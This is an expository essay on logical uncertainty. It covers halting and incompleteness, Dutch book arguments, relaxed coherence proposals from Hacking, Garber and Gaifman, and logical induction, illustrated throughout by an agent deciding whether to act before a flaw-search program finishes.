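# How reasoning agents should act under logical uncertainty about their own computations

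## What is logical uncertainty?

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a claim that follows, or whose negation follows, from what one already knows, when one has not done the reasoning or cannot do it. Someone who knows a method for computing the digits of pi but has not computed the thousandth is logically uncertain about that digit. Probability theory, the standard account of uncertain belief, does not allow for this case because it describes a reasoner who is certain of every logical consequence of what it believes, a condition that philosophers call logical omniscience. Statisticians and philosophers began to write about this problem around the middle of the twentieth century, and logicians, decision theorists and computer scientists have since joined them.

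The gap matters most to an agent that has to act before it has finished thinking. Suppose an agent, human or machine, has a risky plan that will bring a large gain if it is sound and do great damage if it has a flaw. Part of the agent's reasoning is a subroutine (a smaller program) called the flaw search, which checks an endless list of possible flaws one by one. It halts as soon as it finds a real flaw, and otherwise it runs forever. The agent has the search's complete code and data, so its uncertainty about the outcome comes from a lack of time, not from missing facts about the outside world. When the deadline arrives, the search has checked, say, a million candidates without finding a flaw, and the agent must carry out the plan or drop it. To decide, it needs to know the sizes of the gain and the damage, and it needs a credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) that the search would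 halt if it kept running.

### Coins and digits

Whether the flaw search will halt is a different kind of question from whether it will rain on the day of the plan. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with a computer that has one input wire and one output wire. An observer knows exactly which algorithm the computer runs but still cannot predict the output. If the input depends on a coin toss that the observer did not see, the uncertainty is empirical, and the observer has to look at the coin because thinking alone cannot resolve it. If the computer is instead calculating whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is even or odd, and the observer has not done the calculation, the observer could find the answer in a closed room with enough paper.

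Logical uncertainty is uncertainty that reasoning alone could resolve in principle, even if observation could resolve it too. For example, an observer who knows a circuit's design and inputs could work out its output, or wait and read it from the output wire. Most practical questions involve both logical and empirical uncertainty. An engineer who doubts a bridge may be unsure both of the load it will carry and of what the equations imply about that load.

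People's credences about the two kinds of fact look much alike. In *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (2016), the mathematician Qiaochu Yuan asks readers for the 10^100th digit of pi and expects them to give each possible digit a probability of about one tenth. Yet the digit is fixed, and no one has proved that the ten digits appear equally often in pi in the long run. The one-tenth probability describes the person's state of knowledge, and most people would still think it a better answer than a confident "nine".

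### How far thinking can get

A program is a finite list of instructions that a machine can follow without judgement. It halts if it eventually stops, and otherwise it runs forever. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* defines a formal system as a set of axioms and rules of inference explicit enough that a machine can check whether a line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. A proof is a finite sequence of such lines, and a theorem is a sentence that has a proof.

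The standard system for the natural numbers is Peano arithmetic, or PA. Its axioms give the basic facts about zero, the next number, addition and multiplication, as well as the principle of induction: if zero has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every natural number has it. Numbers can encode programs and the steps of their runs, so a sentence of PA can express the claim that a given program halts. If the program does halt, PA has a proof of that claim, because the record of the finished run can be turned into a proof.

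The easiest claims to settle, in principle, are those for which a known method is sure to return an answer. A modern computer can compute the 87,653rd digit of pi in a moment. The same sort of method would give the 10^100th digit, but as far as Yuan knows, nobody has the resources to carry it out. Similarly, running the flaw search for 10^100 steps would show whether it halts within them, but nobody has the computing resources to do that.

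An open conjecture is harder, since nobody knows beforehand whether a search for a proof or a refutation will ever end. In 1742 Christian Goldbach proposed that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A flaw search for this conjecture is a program that tests 4, 6, 8 and so on, and halts at the first even number that is not such a sum. The conjecture is true if and only if the program never halts. It was still open in September 2026, when the Chinese news report *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (新智元, 2026) described the proof of a weaker version.

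In 2016 Garrabrant and colleagues gave two examples of unproved claims with "quite a bit of evidence" behind them. One was the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a column on mathematics and AI, still treated it as unproved on 5 November 2026. The other was the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about the zeros of a function that mathematicians use to study the primes. Levent Alpöge released a proof of the hypothesis on 20 November 2026, as 17 million lines of code in the proof-checking language Lean. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers had checked both the statement and the proof by the next day. The hypothesis already followed from the axioms of mathematics before the proof was released, but the proof moved a rational mathematician's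 credence to near certainty without any news about the physical world.

### What no program and no set of axioms can settle

No general test can determine, for every program, whether it halts. The argument goes back to Alan Turing's work in the 1930s.

Suppose that there were a program H which, given the text of any program and an input for it, always returned a correct verdict: "halts" or "runs forever". Then one could write another program, D, which takes the text of a program p and does the following:

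1. It uses H to find out whether p halts when p receives its own text as input.
2. If the verdict is "halts", D goes into an endless loop.
3. If the verdict is "runs forever", D halts at once.

Now we run D on its own text. If D halts, then H must have returned "halts", so D went into its loop and did not halt. If D runs forever, then H must have returned "runs forever", so D halted. Both cases lead to a contradiction. We assumed only that H exists, so H does not exist.

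This result rules out a method that works for every search the agent might write, but the agent can still analyze many particular programs. A programmer can often see at a glance that a loop will end, and the flaw search may be one of the easy cases.

Because no program can decide halting for every program, PA cannot settle every halting question, assuming its proofs about halting are never wrong. If PA could prove, for every program, either that it halts or that it does not, a machine could decide halting by listing PA's theorems until the answer for a given program appeared. Any program whose halting question PA leaves open must run forever, because if it halted, PA could prove that it did.

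Kurt Gödel had already proved the general result in a different way. His first incompleteness theorem, as J. Barkley Rosser strengthened it in 1936, states that any consistent formal system containing a certain amount of arithmetic is incomplete, meaning that some sentence in its language has neither a proof nor a disproof in the system. (A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation.) Adding that sentence as an axiom does not make the system complete, because the enlarged system has other sentences it can neither prove nor disprove.

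Unprovability is always relative to a particular system, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, so the theorem does not show that some truths are beyond all proof, although it is often misread that way. Goodstein's theorem, for example, states that certain sequences of numbers, which grow enormously at first, all eventually reach zero. Reuben Goodstein proved it in 1944 by methods that go beyond PA, and in 1982 Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that it cannot be proved in PA. An agent that reasons only in PA could therefore search forever for a proof of Goodstein's theorem without finding one.

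The definition of logical uncertainty needs some care when the agent's axioms cannot settle a question. The code of the flaw search determines whether it halts, even if the axioms are too weak to prove that it runs forever, so there is a fact for the agent to be uncertain about. The continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, is a harder case. The usual axioms of set theory can neither prove nor disprove it, and it may have no truth value at all. The questions about programs that matter for the flaw search do not raise that doubt.

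### Why probability theory requires omniscience

Under the axioms of probability, no probability is below 0 and a logical truth has probability 1. If two claims exclude each other, the probability that either holds is the sum of their probabilities. Credences that obey these axioms, and so respect every logical implication, are called coherent.

Suppose that A implies B. Then B is true in exactly two ways that exclude each other: either A is true, or B is true and A is not. The addition rule gives

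P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A),

and since the last term cannot be negative, P(A) ≤ P(B).

This is sensible when the reasoner can see the implication. The weaker version of Goldbach's conjecture mentioned above is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. A prime has one prime factor, so Goldbach's conjecture implies the weaker claim, and anyone more confident in the conjecture than in the weaker claim would be making a mistake.

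But the rule also applies to implications that nobody has noticed. Garrabrant and colleagues use the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, it is a theorem of arithmetic, so even the trivial fact that 1 + 1 = 2 implies it. A coherent reasoner must therefore be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, and so completely sure. If the claim is false, its negation is a theorem, and the reasoner must give the claim probability 0. A coherent reasoner must likewise be certain of every other theorem, however long its shortest proof. This property is called logical omniscience, and it follows from the axioms without any assumption about how clever the reasoner is.

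Coherence has odd consequences for the flaw search if the agent is certain of the axioms of PA. If the search halts, PA has a proof that it does, so a coherent agent gives halting a credence of 1 before the search starts. If the search runs forever and PA has a proof of that, the coherent credence is 0. A coherent agent can be in doubt only if the search runs forever and PA has no proof of it. Yuan makes the same point in terms of models, which are mathematical structures in which the axioms of PA hold. A coherent reasoner who accepts PA can be unsure which of these structures is the true system of numbers, but the digits of pi are the same in all of them. So a coherent agent can be unsure only about questions that no further computing or proof in PA would settle.

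Some versions of the axioms require certainty only about tautologies, sentences that are true by virtue of words such as "and", "not" and "if". Even this weaker requirement is unreasonable. In *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, Pettigrew (2020) imagines a first-year student who has just learned to test sentences with truth tables and meets Peirce's law, "if (if (if p then q) then p) then p". A four-row table proves that it is a tautology. Pettigrew judges that a student who starts the table less than certain, and grows more confident with each row, is surely not irrational. For a formula with a hundred letters, the table would have 2^100 rows, more than 10^30, so no one will ever write it out.

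### The bookie who has done the calculation

The best-known reason to accept such demanding axioms is the Dutch book argument of Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees one side a loss. The argument treats credences as fair prices, so an agent with a credence of 0.6 in a claim is willing to buy or sell, for 60 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. Suppose the agent also has a credence of 0.6 in the claim's negation. A bookie can then sell the agent a ticket on each for a total of $1.20. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the agent loses 20 cents whether or not the claim is true.

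The same can happen to anyone who breaks any of the axioms. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently published a converse result in 1955, showing that agents who obey the axioms are safe from any finite set of such bets. The conclusion is that one's credences ought to be coherent. Pettigrew describes a second argument for the same conclusion, due to James Joyce: for any incoherent credences, there are others that are certain to be more accurate.

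A bookie can easily exploit an agent that doubts a logical truth. If the agent's credence in the sentence is q, where q is less than 1, the bookie can pay the agent q dollars for a ticket that pays $1 if the sentence is true. The sentence is true, so the agent loses 1 − q dollars.

Suppose instead that the agent admits its uncertainty about pi and gives a credence of 0.5 to the claim that the 87,653rd digit is even. The bookie has run a program and knows the digit, so the bookie pays the agent 50 cents for a ticket on the correct answer, "even" or "odd", and makes 50 cents without risk. The agent can lose money on the flaw search in the same way. Suppose that its credence in halting is 0.2, that the search would halt at step one trillion, and that a bookie with a faster machine has already run it that far. The bookie buys a ticket on halting for 20 cents and collects $1.

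Taken literally, the argument implies that these losses show the agent is irrational, but they are weaker evidence of irrationality than the loss on the two 60-cent tickets. With the tickets, the bookie needed only the agent's own prices, and the agent could have found the mistake by adding them up. To profit from the digit of pi, the bookie had to know something the agent did not. A bookie who had peeked at a hidden coin could win money from the agent in the same way, and nobody would call the agent irrational for that. The digit does follow from what the agent already knows, unlike the coin, as a defender of the argument can point out, but this doesn't help an agent that has no time to work it out.

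The argument therefore depends on what counts as a "sure" loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* distinguishes a loss that is bound to happen, given the logical facts, from one that somebody could foresee. If only foreseeable losses count, an agent may give some credence to a logical falsehood that nobody has yet refuted, and the argument no longer supports omniscience. Requiring a mechanical way to detect every such loss doesn't repair the argument, because no program can determine for every sentence whether it is a logical truth.

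The entry also considers an agent who must post odds on a sentence that is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, without knowing which. Any price strictly between 0 and 1 guarantees a loss to a well-informed bookie. A price of 0 or 1 might be right, so an agent determined to avoid a sure loss should pick one of them blindly. In the digit of pi example, this does not reduce the average loss. A price of 50 cents is certain to lose 50 cents, while a blind guess loses either nothing or a dollar, which the agent considers equally likely. The guess also misrepresents the agent's evidence by expressing confidence that the evidence doesn't support. The Dutch book argument is therefore a poor guide for someone who has not done the calculation.

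### Good and Savage

Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of the problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950. Good saw that a reasoner's credences can satisfy both coherence and Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising credences in light of evidence, only if the reasoner is logically omniscient. He proposed a weaker form of coherence that a limited reasoner could meet, and he wanted a method for assigning probabilities that a reasoner could actually compute.

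In 1967, Leonard Savage, who had done much to establish the theory of personal probability, described a difficulty with it. A person who has to bet on a remote digit of pi must compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation costs more than the prize. The theory's ideal reasoner already knows the digit, and the theory gives no guidance to someone who would have to spend $1,000 on computation to find it when only $10 is at stake. Savage asked whether the theory could be amended to allow for the cost of thinking. He suspected that any such amendment would lead to paradox, but he could not prove it.

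## What can replace full coherence?

In the pages directly after Savage's paper in *Philosophy of Science*, the philosopher Ian Hacking (1967) responded to Savage's question about the effort of thinking. He proposed a weaker kind of coherence, which requires an agent's credences to respect only the implications it has noticed. Later proposals relax the axioms in other ways. All of them let an agent doubt a theorem, but they differ in how much they constrain its credences.

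### Only the implications one has noticed

A Dutch book must lose the agent money in every possible world, where a world is a complete way for things to be. The standard argument counts only logically possible worlds. Hacking counted every "personally possible" world, meaning one that the agent has not yet ruled out by observation, proof or any other thinking. After a million failed checks, the agent has ruled out the worlds in which the flaw search halts on one of its first million candidates. Worlds in which it halts later or runs forever are still open, even though the search's code makes one of these two groups logically impossible. A bookie with a faster machine can still win the agent's money, but the bets do not lose the agent money in every world open to it, so Hacking's rule allows a credence of 0.2 in halting.

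Pettigrew states the rule exactly. Each world assigns 1 to every sentence that is true in it and 0 to every sentence that is false. The agent's credences must be a weighted average of these assignments, taken over its personally possible worlds. Suppose an agent has credences in three sentences, A, B and C, where C is the sentence "A or B", but the agent has not looked closely enough to see this. All eight combinations of truth values are then open to it, and any credences are a weighted average of those eight, so the rule allows the agent to be less confident in C than in A.

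Once the agent notices that C is equivalent to "A or B", only four combinations of truth values remain possible. Its credence in C must be at least as high as its credence in A and its credence in B, and no higher than their sum. If it later learns that A and B exclude each other, its credence in C must equal that sum, which is the ordinary addition rule. The axioms of probability thus come to apply again one by one, as the agent works out the logical relations they depend on.

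Pettigrew also extends Hacking's rule to learning. An agent that rules out some worlds should set their weights to zero and scale up the other weights until they add to 1 again. In one of Pettigrew's examples, an agent is about to finish a truth table that will show whether A and B are both true. It turns out that they are not:

| Possibility | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| A and B both true | 2/12 | 0 |
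| Only A true | 1/12 | 1/10 |
| Only B true | 6/12 | 6/10 |
| Neither true | 3/12 | 3/10 |

The agent's credence in A falls from 1/4 to 1/10, in B from 2/3 to 3/5, and in "A or B" from 3/4 to 7/10. It can make this change even if it never had a credence in the sentence "A and B are not both true". Pettigrew shows that if an agent plans to update in any other way, a bookie can offer it some bets before it learns the new fact and others afterward that together lose the agent money in every world it considers possible.

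The usual complaint against Hacking's rule is that it is too easy to obey, since an agent that never reasons rules out nothing. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, ask what distinction remains between coherent and incoherent credences if agents determine their own space of possibilities. Pettigrew answers that we can still criticize a lazy agent for failing to think. If the agent expects the benefit of some reasoning to its later decisions to outweigh the time and effort involved, it ought to do the reasoning. Pettigrew would be irrational to doubt de Morgan's laws, having worked through them a hundred times, while a first-year student might not be.

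This answer explains when an agent should keep thinking, but it helps less once the agent has run out of time. Hacking's rule allows the agent to be uncertain but doesn't determine how uncertain it should be. If the deadline arrives while the flaw search is still running, credences of 0.01 and 0.99 in halting both satisfy the rule.

### Learning that a theory explains an old fact

Philosophers of science came to the same problem from another direction. In 1915 Albert Einstein argued for a new theory of gravity by showing that it explained an oddity in the orbit of Mercury, which astronomers had established more than half a century earlier. In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out that Bayesian theory cannot make sense of this argument. Let T be the theory and E the fact about Mercury. Einstein was already certain of E, so P(E) = 1 and P(T and E) = P(T). Then

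P(T given E) = P(T and E) / P(E) = P(T),

and E gives no support to T. This is the problem of old evidence.

In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), Daniel Garber traced the problem to logical omniscience. He argued that Einstein became more confident because he discovered that T implies E, which an omniscient reasoner could never discover because it would already know it. Garber also found it absurd that Bayesian theory treats ignorance of logic much more harshly than ignorance of facts. In his view, not knowing the least prime above one million is no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

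Garber's solution is to add "T implies E" to the agent's language as a new basic sentence, one that the agent can doubt and later learn. Eells, in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence* (1990), describes the system and the one rule that ties the new sentences to the old ones:

P(A and B and "A implies B") = P(A and "A implies B").

One weaker requirement is that an agent certain of both A and "A implies B" must also be certain of B. Suppose a physicist is certain of E and gives a credence of 0.2 to "T is true and implies E", 0.1 to "T is true and does not imply E", 0.2 to "T is false and implies E", and 0.5 to "T is false and does not imply E". The physicist's credence in T is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. If a calculation then shows that T implies E, that credence rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.5, even though the physicist was already certain of E.

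The new sentence is essential. Pettigrew points out that merely ruling out the world in which T is true and E is false would not change the credences of a physicist who is certain of E, because she already gives that world zero credence.

Eells notes that Garber's rule does not pin down what "implies" means. The rule still holds if one reads "A implies B" as "A and B", or as "A if and only if B". Only our informal understanding of the new sentence makes it a claim about logic. Garber also gives little argument that learning the implication *should* raise the physicist's credence in T. It does so with the numbers above, but with 0.1 for "T is true and implies E" and 0.2 for "T is true and does not imply E", credence in T would have risen only from 0.3 to 1/3, and other numbers would make it fall. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey took up this part of the problem in 1983. In *Putting on the Garber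 Style?* (2017), Howson argues that no approach of this type can solve the problem of old evidence, and that a classical Bayesian solution exists.

Garber's system only partly helps a bounded agent. An agent in the system can doubt that the axioms of PA imply that the flaw search halts, but it must still be certain of every tautology, including those whose truth tables are too large for anyone to write out.

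### A limited set of sentences

The logician Haim Gaifman (2004) instead required coherence only within a limited set of sentences. The agent may give two equivalent sentences different credences if proving their equivalence requires sentences outside the set. For the flaw search, the set might contain the search's code, the record of its first million checks and some simple consequences of these. The agent must then be certain that none of those checks found a flaw. It must also be at least as confident that the search halts within three million checks as that it halts within two million. Even if the search would halt at step one trillion, the agent can reasonably doubt that it would, because the record that proves it lies far outside the set. With more time, the agent can enlarge the set.

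This is closer than Garber's system to how a limited reasoner works, because the boundary depends on resources. But Seidenfeld and colleagues object that the boundary need not match what an agent has thought through. A person can overlook a short step between two sentences inside the set, and can know a distant theorem because a colleague mentioned it. They add that none of the proposals by Hacking, Garber and Gaifman includes a theory of how an agent should use its modified credences to make decisions.

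### Degrees of incoherence

Seidenfeld and colleagues prefer to accept that uncertainty about mathematics is incoherent and measure how incoherent it is. De Finetti's test only sorts credences into coherent and incoherent. Rounding coherent credences to two or ten decimal places may make them incoherent in either case, but rounding to two places can make them much more so.

Their measure divides the loss that a bookie can guarantee by the amount at risk. The agent that bought two 60-cent tickets, one on a claim and one on its negation, put $1.20 at risk and was sure to lose 20 cents, so its rate of loss was 0.20 / 1.20, or about 17%. At 51 cents a ticket, the rate would be about 2%. In general, if exactly one of a set of claims must be true and an agent's credences in them add up to a number q above 1, the highest rate of loss a bookie can guarantee is (q − 1)/q.

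For a single mathematical claim, they divide by the size of the stake instead. The degree of incoherence is then the distance between the agent's credence and the claim's truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The sixth decimal digit of pi is 2, so an agent that gives this claim a credence of 0.1 is incoherent to degree 0.9.

An incoherent agent of this kind can still learn. Seidenfeld and colleagues imagine drawing random points from a circle with a square inscribed in it, where each point has a probability of 2/π of landing in the square. The agent treats this probability as unknown and starts by considering every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. After observing 10^16 points, it would typically be more than 99.9% sure that the probability lies in a range so narrow that the sixth decimal digit of pi must be 2. Its starting credences were incoherent because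 mathematics determines the value of 2/π, but its degree of incoherence approaches zero as it uses Bayes' rule to update on more points.

Applying this to the flaw search raises two difficulties. First, the theorem behind the example assumes that the agent has coherent probabilities for the data under each hypothesis. Geometry gives these probabilities for random points in a circle, but the agent has no comparable figure for how likely a million failed checks would be if the search were going to halt eventually. Second, the agent cannot compute its own degree of incoherence. If its credence in halting is 0.2, the degree is 0.8 if the search halts and 0.2 if it does not, so the agent would have to answer the original question to know which. The measure works well for an observer who knows the mathematics and wants to grade an agent that does not.

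### Is omniscience still the ideal?

Some philosophers accept that real agents are not logically omniscient but see no reason to change the standard. They treat omniscience as an idealization, like a frictionless surface in physics. No agent meets the ideal, but it explains what real agents are approximating.

One argument for this view is that the requirement cannot be removed completely. Titelbaum's *Rationality's Fixed Point* begins with the principle that one should be at least as confident in a claim as in anything that implies it. This seems hard to deny, since nobody should be surer that the Yankees will win the World Series than that they will play in it. But the same principle led to omniscience in the previous section. One can limit it to implications that are obvious enough, but some logical truths will always remain compulsory. If an agent may doubt that "all humans are mortal"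 implies "Socrates is mortal", then it may be more confident in the first than in the second, and learning that Socrates is mortal may no longer support the general claim. Garber's system keeps the tautologies compulsory, and Gaifman's does the same for a class of logical truths.

Titelbaum's broader claim, the fixed point thesis, is that mistakes about what rationality requires are themselves failures of rationality. Titelbaum argues that misleading evidence can make it reasonable to hold a false belief about the weather, but never about the requirements of rational belief. Unlike Hacking's view, the thesis makes some truths binding on an agent whether or not the agent has noticed them. Titelbaum leaves open whether the requirements should cover only what is sufficiently obvious or accessible to the agent, so the thesis supports a small core of compulsory logic and does not require an agent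 to know whether an arbitrary program halts.

Jennifer Carr (2022) defends an ideal standard on different grounds. Theories of bounded rationality excuse some human limits, such as slow processing and poor memory, but not others, such as implicit bias. Carr argues that only convention separates the two groups, and that an ideal standard needs no such line. David Thorstad (2024) replies that the line falls between an agent's fixed cognitive architecture, such as its working memory capacity, and everything else about it. Lopez-Wild, who compares the two arguments in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, thinks that Thorstad makes a good case, but that the resulting standards vary too much from one agent to the next. But if we call every human irrational, we can't distinguish a careful planner from someone who consults tea leaves.

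Pettigrew's account accommodates part of the ideal view. Logical omniscience is the right standard for an agent that can reason instantly and without using any resources, because such an agent would never expect learning a logical truth to make its decisions worse. It could still be ignorant of the weather, because it would have to go and look. This explains why the ideal covers logic and not empirical facts, but it gives an agent with a deadline no reason to regard its own logical uncertainty as a defect.

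Lopez-Wild suggests a test that applies to all agents, including humans and machines. In computable Bayesian epistemology, a norm binds an agent only if some program could satisfy it, ignoring limits on time and memory. Even without those limits, no program can satisfy the norm of coherence about arithmetic.

### When "for all" has to match its instances

The reason has to do with claims about all numbers. "The flaw search never halts" means that for every number n, the search has not halted by step n. It seems natural that an agent's credence in the general claim should be the limit of its credences in longer and longer lists of instances. In symbols, if F(n) is any property of numbers,

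P(for all x, F(x)) = the limit, as n grows, of P(F(0) and F(1) and … and F(n)).

This is the Gaifman condition, which Gaifman introduced in 1964. For "there is" claims, the rule uses "or" instead of "and". Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, explain why so many theories include it. If the objects form an endless list, "all swans are white" means only that each swan on the list is white. They prove that anyone who defines coherence over worlds that contain exactly the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on is committed to the condition, whether or not they state it as a separate axiom.

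Suppose an agent's credences satisfy the Gaifman condition, give probability 1 to every theorem of PA, and add up in the usual way for claims that PA proves incompatible. If the flaw search never halts, PA can prove for each n that it has not halted by step n, because checking this takes only a finite computation. Every finite conjunction of these claims therefore has probability 1, so by the Gaifman condition the agent must be certain that the search never halts, even if PA can't prove it. Such an agent would answer every halting question correctly, so no program could compute its credences.

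Mercier and colleagues show that the same reasoning extends to the whole of arithmetic:

1. Take a claim that a mechanical check can settle, such as "the search halts at step 7". PA proves it if it is true and refutes it if it is false, so its credence is 1 or 0 accordingly.
2. Take a claim that some number passes such a check. If it is true, one of its instances has credence 1, and so does the claim. If it is false, every instance has credence 0, every finite list joined by "or" has credence 0, and the limit is 0.
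3. The credence in a negation is 1 minus the credence in the original claim. This covers claims that all numbers pass a check.
4. Repeat the argument for claims that put "there is" or "for all" in front of claims already covered. Every sentence of arithmetic is equivalent to one that this procedure reaches in finitely many steps.

Only one assignment of credences satisfies all the conditions, and it gives 1 to every arithmetical truth and 0 to every arithmetical falsehood.

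No formula of arithmetic can define this assignment, which puts it further out of reach than one that is merely uncomputable. No program can decide halting, for example, but the formula "there is a step at which this program stops" defines it. Alfred Tarski's theorem on truth shows that when numbers stand for sentences, no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true ones. If such a formula existed, one could use Gödel's methods to build a sentence L equivalent to "L is not among the true sentences", and L would be true if and only if it was not true. The assignment gives credence 1 to exactly the true sentences, so if a formula could define the agent's credences, "the sentence with number n has credence 1" would define truth, which Tarski ruled out.

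Gaifman and Marc Snir knew of this difficulty in 1982, so they required only that credences in simple empirical sentences be definable, since those determine the rest. Mercier and colleagues reply that this abandons the purpose of having arithmetic in the language, which was to express and weigh more complex hypotheses. The weaker requirement also does not help an agent that is uncertain about arithmetic itself, such as whether a program halts.

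### Computable only in the limit

Dropping the Gaifman condition helps somewhat. Mercier and colleagues keep the other two requirements, certainty about theorems and the addition rule for claims that PA proves incompatible, and construct credences that satisfy both. They go through all the sentences of arithmetic in order, accepting each one unless PA and the sentences already accepted refute it, in which case they accept its negation. Accepted sentences get a credence of 1 and all others 0. For credences in between, they start the procedure from several sets of assumptions about the empirical world and take a weighted average of the results.

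No program can carry out the procedure directly, because it would have to determine whether a refutation exists. But a program can accept each sentence provisionally, keep searching for refutations, and revise its list when it finds one. Each sentence's status eventually stops changing, so the resulting credences are computable in the limit, meaning that a program can produce a sequence of estimates that converges to each of them.

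Suppose the flaw search runs forever but PA cannot prove it. If "the search halts" comes up early enough in the procedure's list, nothing refutes it, and the agent becomes certain of a falsehood. Its credences are still coherent, even though it is also certain, for each n, that the search has not halted by step n. The Gaifman condition excludes this combination. Without it, the agent can give weight to models of PA in which the search halts at an extra "number" larger than all the ordinary ones.

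Mercier and colleagues prove that no program can compute coherent credences to any desired accuracy. If a program could, it could also go through the sentences of arithmetic one by one, choosing each sentence or its negation so that everything chosen so far has a joint probability above zero. At least one of the two always qualifies, and the program would find one that does by computing with increasing accuracy. The chosen sentences would form a complete and consistent extension of PA, but Rosser's version of Gödel's theorem shows that no program can list such an extension.

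Mercier and colleagues prove the same for credences that a program can only approach steadily from below, or only from above. Such credences would have been useful, because the agent would always know that the final credence was no lower, or no higher, than its current estimate. With credences that are computable only in the limit, the agent never has such a guarantee. An estimate that has stayed at 0.2 for a billion steps may still end at 0.9. Statisticians also rely on methods that are exact only in the limit, but they can often work out how fast the error shrinks. Mercier and colleagues have no such rate, and conclude that for finite beings "a miss here is as good as a mile". This weakens the idea that bounded agents approximate a coherent ideal, because even agents that are moving towards it cannot tell how close they are.

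### Keeping a part of the Gaifman condition

An agent might keep only the most attractive part of the Gaifman condition, requiring that its credence approach 1 in every true claim that all numbers pass some mechanical check, such as "the flaw search never halts". Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in 2013 that if a program computes such credences and they meet some modest coherence conditions, then for any threshold above zero, the credence in some other true claim ends up below it. These other claims have the form "for every n there is a t such that …", as does the twin prime conjecture.

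A sentence about the agent's own credences shows how the conflict arises. Suppose a program computes the agent's credences for each day, and the credence in each sentence converges to a limit. Gödel's methods yield a sentence G that is equivalent to the claim that the agent's credence in G is below 0.01 on infinitely many days.

Suppose G is false. Then from some day on, the agent's credence in G is always at least 0.01. This claim is true and can be checked mechanically for each later day, so the agent's credence in it approaches 1. But the claim implies that G is false, so the credence in G must approach 0, which contradicts its staying at 0.01 or above. Therefore G is true. The agent's credence in G then falls below 0.01 on infinitely many days, so its limit cannot be higher than 0.01. The same argument works with one in a billion in place of 0.01.

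The sentence G is artificial, and the result doesn't suggest that an agent must come to doubt the twin prime conjecture. But it rules out a general policy of trusting a generalization once enough instances are confirmed while also expecting to do well on more complex claims.

### A standard for credences today

A computable agent therefore cannot have coherent credences about arithmetic on any given day, however fast its hardware. Its credences can become coherent in the limit, provided it gives up the full Gaifman condition. But the agent with the flaw search has to act on a particular day, and coherence in the limit does not constrain that day's credences. Replacing the first billion days of credences with arbitrary numbers would not change the limit.

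Mercier and colleagues suggest exploring a more modest requirement, that an agent that has learned A, and has learned that A implies B, should be certain of B. This resembles Garber's rule and, like Hacking's, would barely constrain the agent's credence in halting. A useful standard would also have to penalize the agent for ignoring patterns it has the resources to detect, but not for being uncertain about theorems it has had no time to prove. Garrabrant and colleagues proposed such a standard in 2016, under which no betting strategy that a program can carry out efficiently can exploit the agent's prices.

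## How does logical induction set odds on unproved claims?

Like Hacking's rule, logical induction evaluates bets by the worlds still open to the agent. But it tests a sequence of credences, one set for each day, against every efficient betting strategy. A well-informed bookie may still win some money from an agent that passes, but no efficient strategy can win unlimited money from it while risking only a limited amount.

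### Sentences as shares

Garrabrant and colleagues start from the $1 tickets of the Dutch book argument, which they call shares. Every sentence of a formal language, such as that of PA, has a share, and each day the agent posts its credences as the prices at which it must buy or sell. They call the sequence of daily price lists a market and require that a program can compute it.

"Logical Induction" compares the agent to a person filling in a large spreadsheet, with a row for each sentence and a column for each day. The spreadsheet separates what the agent has worked out from what it could work out. Most people know at once that 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 is even, but they have to count the ones in a long sum, and the correct answer isn't in the spreadsheet until they do.

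Proofs reach the market through a deductive process, a procedure that lists more and more theorems as the days pass. In the standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem of PA that has a proof of at most n characters. Another example is a public database to which mathematicians submit machine-checked proofs. An agent that only waited for the list to grow would learn nothing about a claim until its proof arrived. The aim is to have good prices well before then.

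### Traders

A trader is a program that takes the day number n and returns that day's trading strategy, which is a formula that turns the prices so far, including today's, into orders to buy or sell shares. The program must produce the formula in a number of steps that is at most some polynomial in n, such as n² or 5n³. This limit rises each day, but much more slowly than an exponential such as 2^n.

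One simple trader compares the price of a sentence A with the price of "not not A". If A is cheaper by 5 cents, it buys 0.05 shares of A and sells 0.05 shares of "not not A". The two shares always have the same value, so the trader gains a quarter of a cent, whatever A is about, without predicting whether A is true. Garrabrant and colleagues see this as an important difference from the usual ways of combining expert advice, in which every expert has to make predictions. A trader can improve the prices by exploiting a single inconsistency between them.

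The formula must also be continuous, so that a tiny change in prices can make only a tiny change in the orders. This matters because prices and trades depend on each other. For example, a trader might buy a share of the sentence "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents" whenever the price is below 50 cents and sell one otherwise. This trader would trade at every price. A continuous trader that buys at some prices and sells at others must do neither at some price in between.

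### What counts as exploitation

PA can neither prove nor refute some sentences, so shares in them never pay out. Logical induction therefore measures a trader's success by valuing its holdings in every world consistent with the theorems listed so far. Such a world labels every sentence true or false, respects "and", "or" and "not", and makes every listed theorem true. It may contain contradictions that the listed theorems don't yet rule out. Early on, for instance, the 10^100th digit of pi is both a 7 and an 8 in some worlds.

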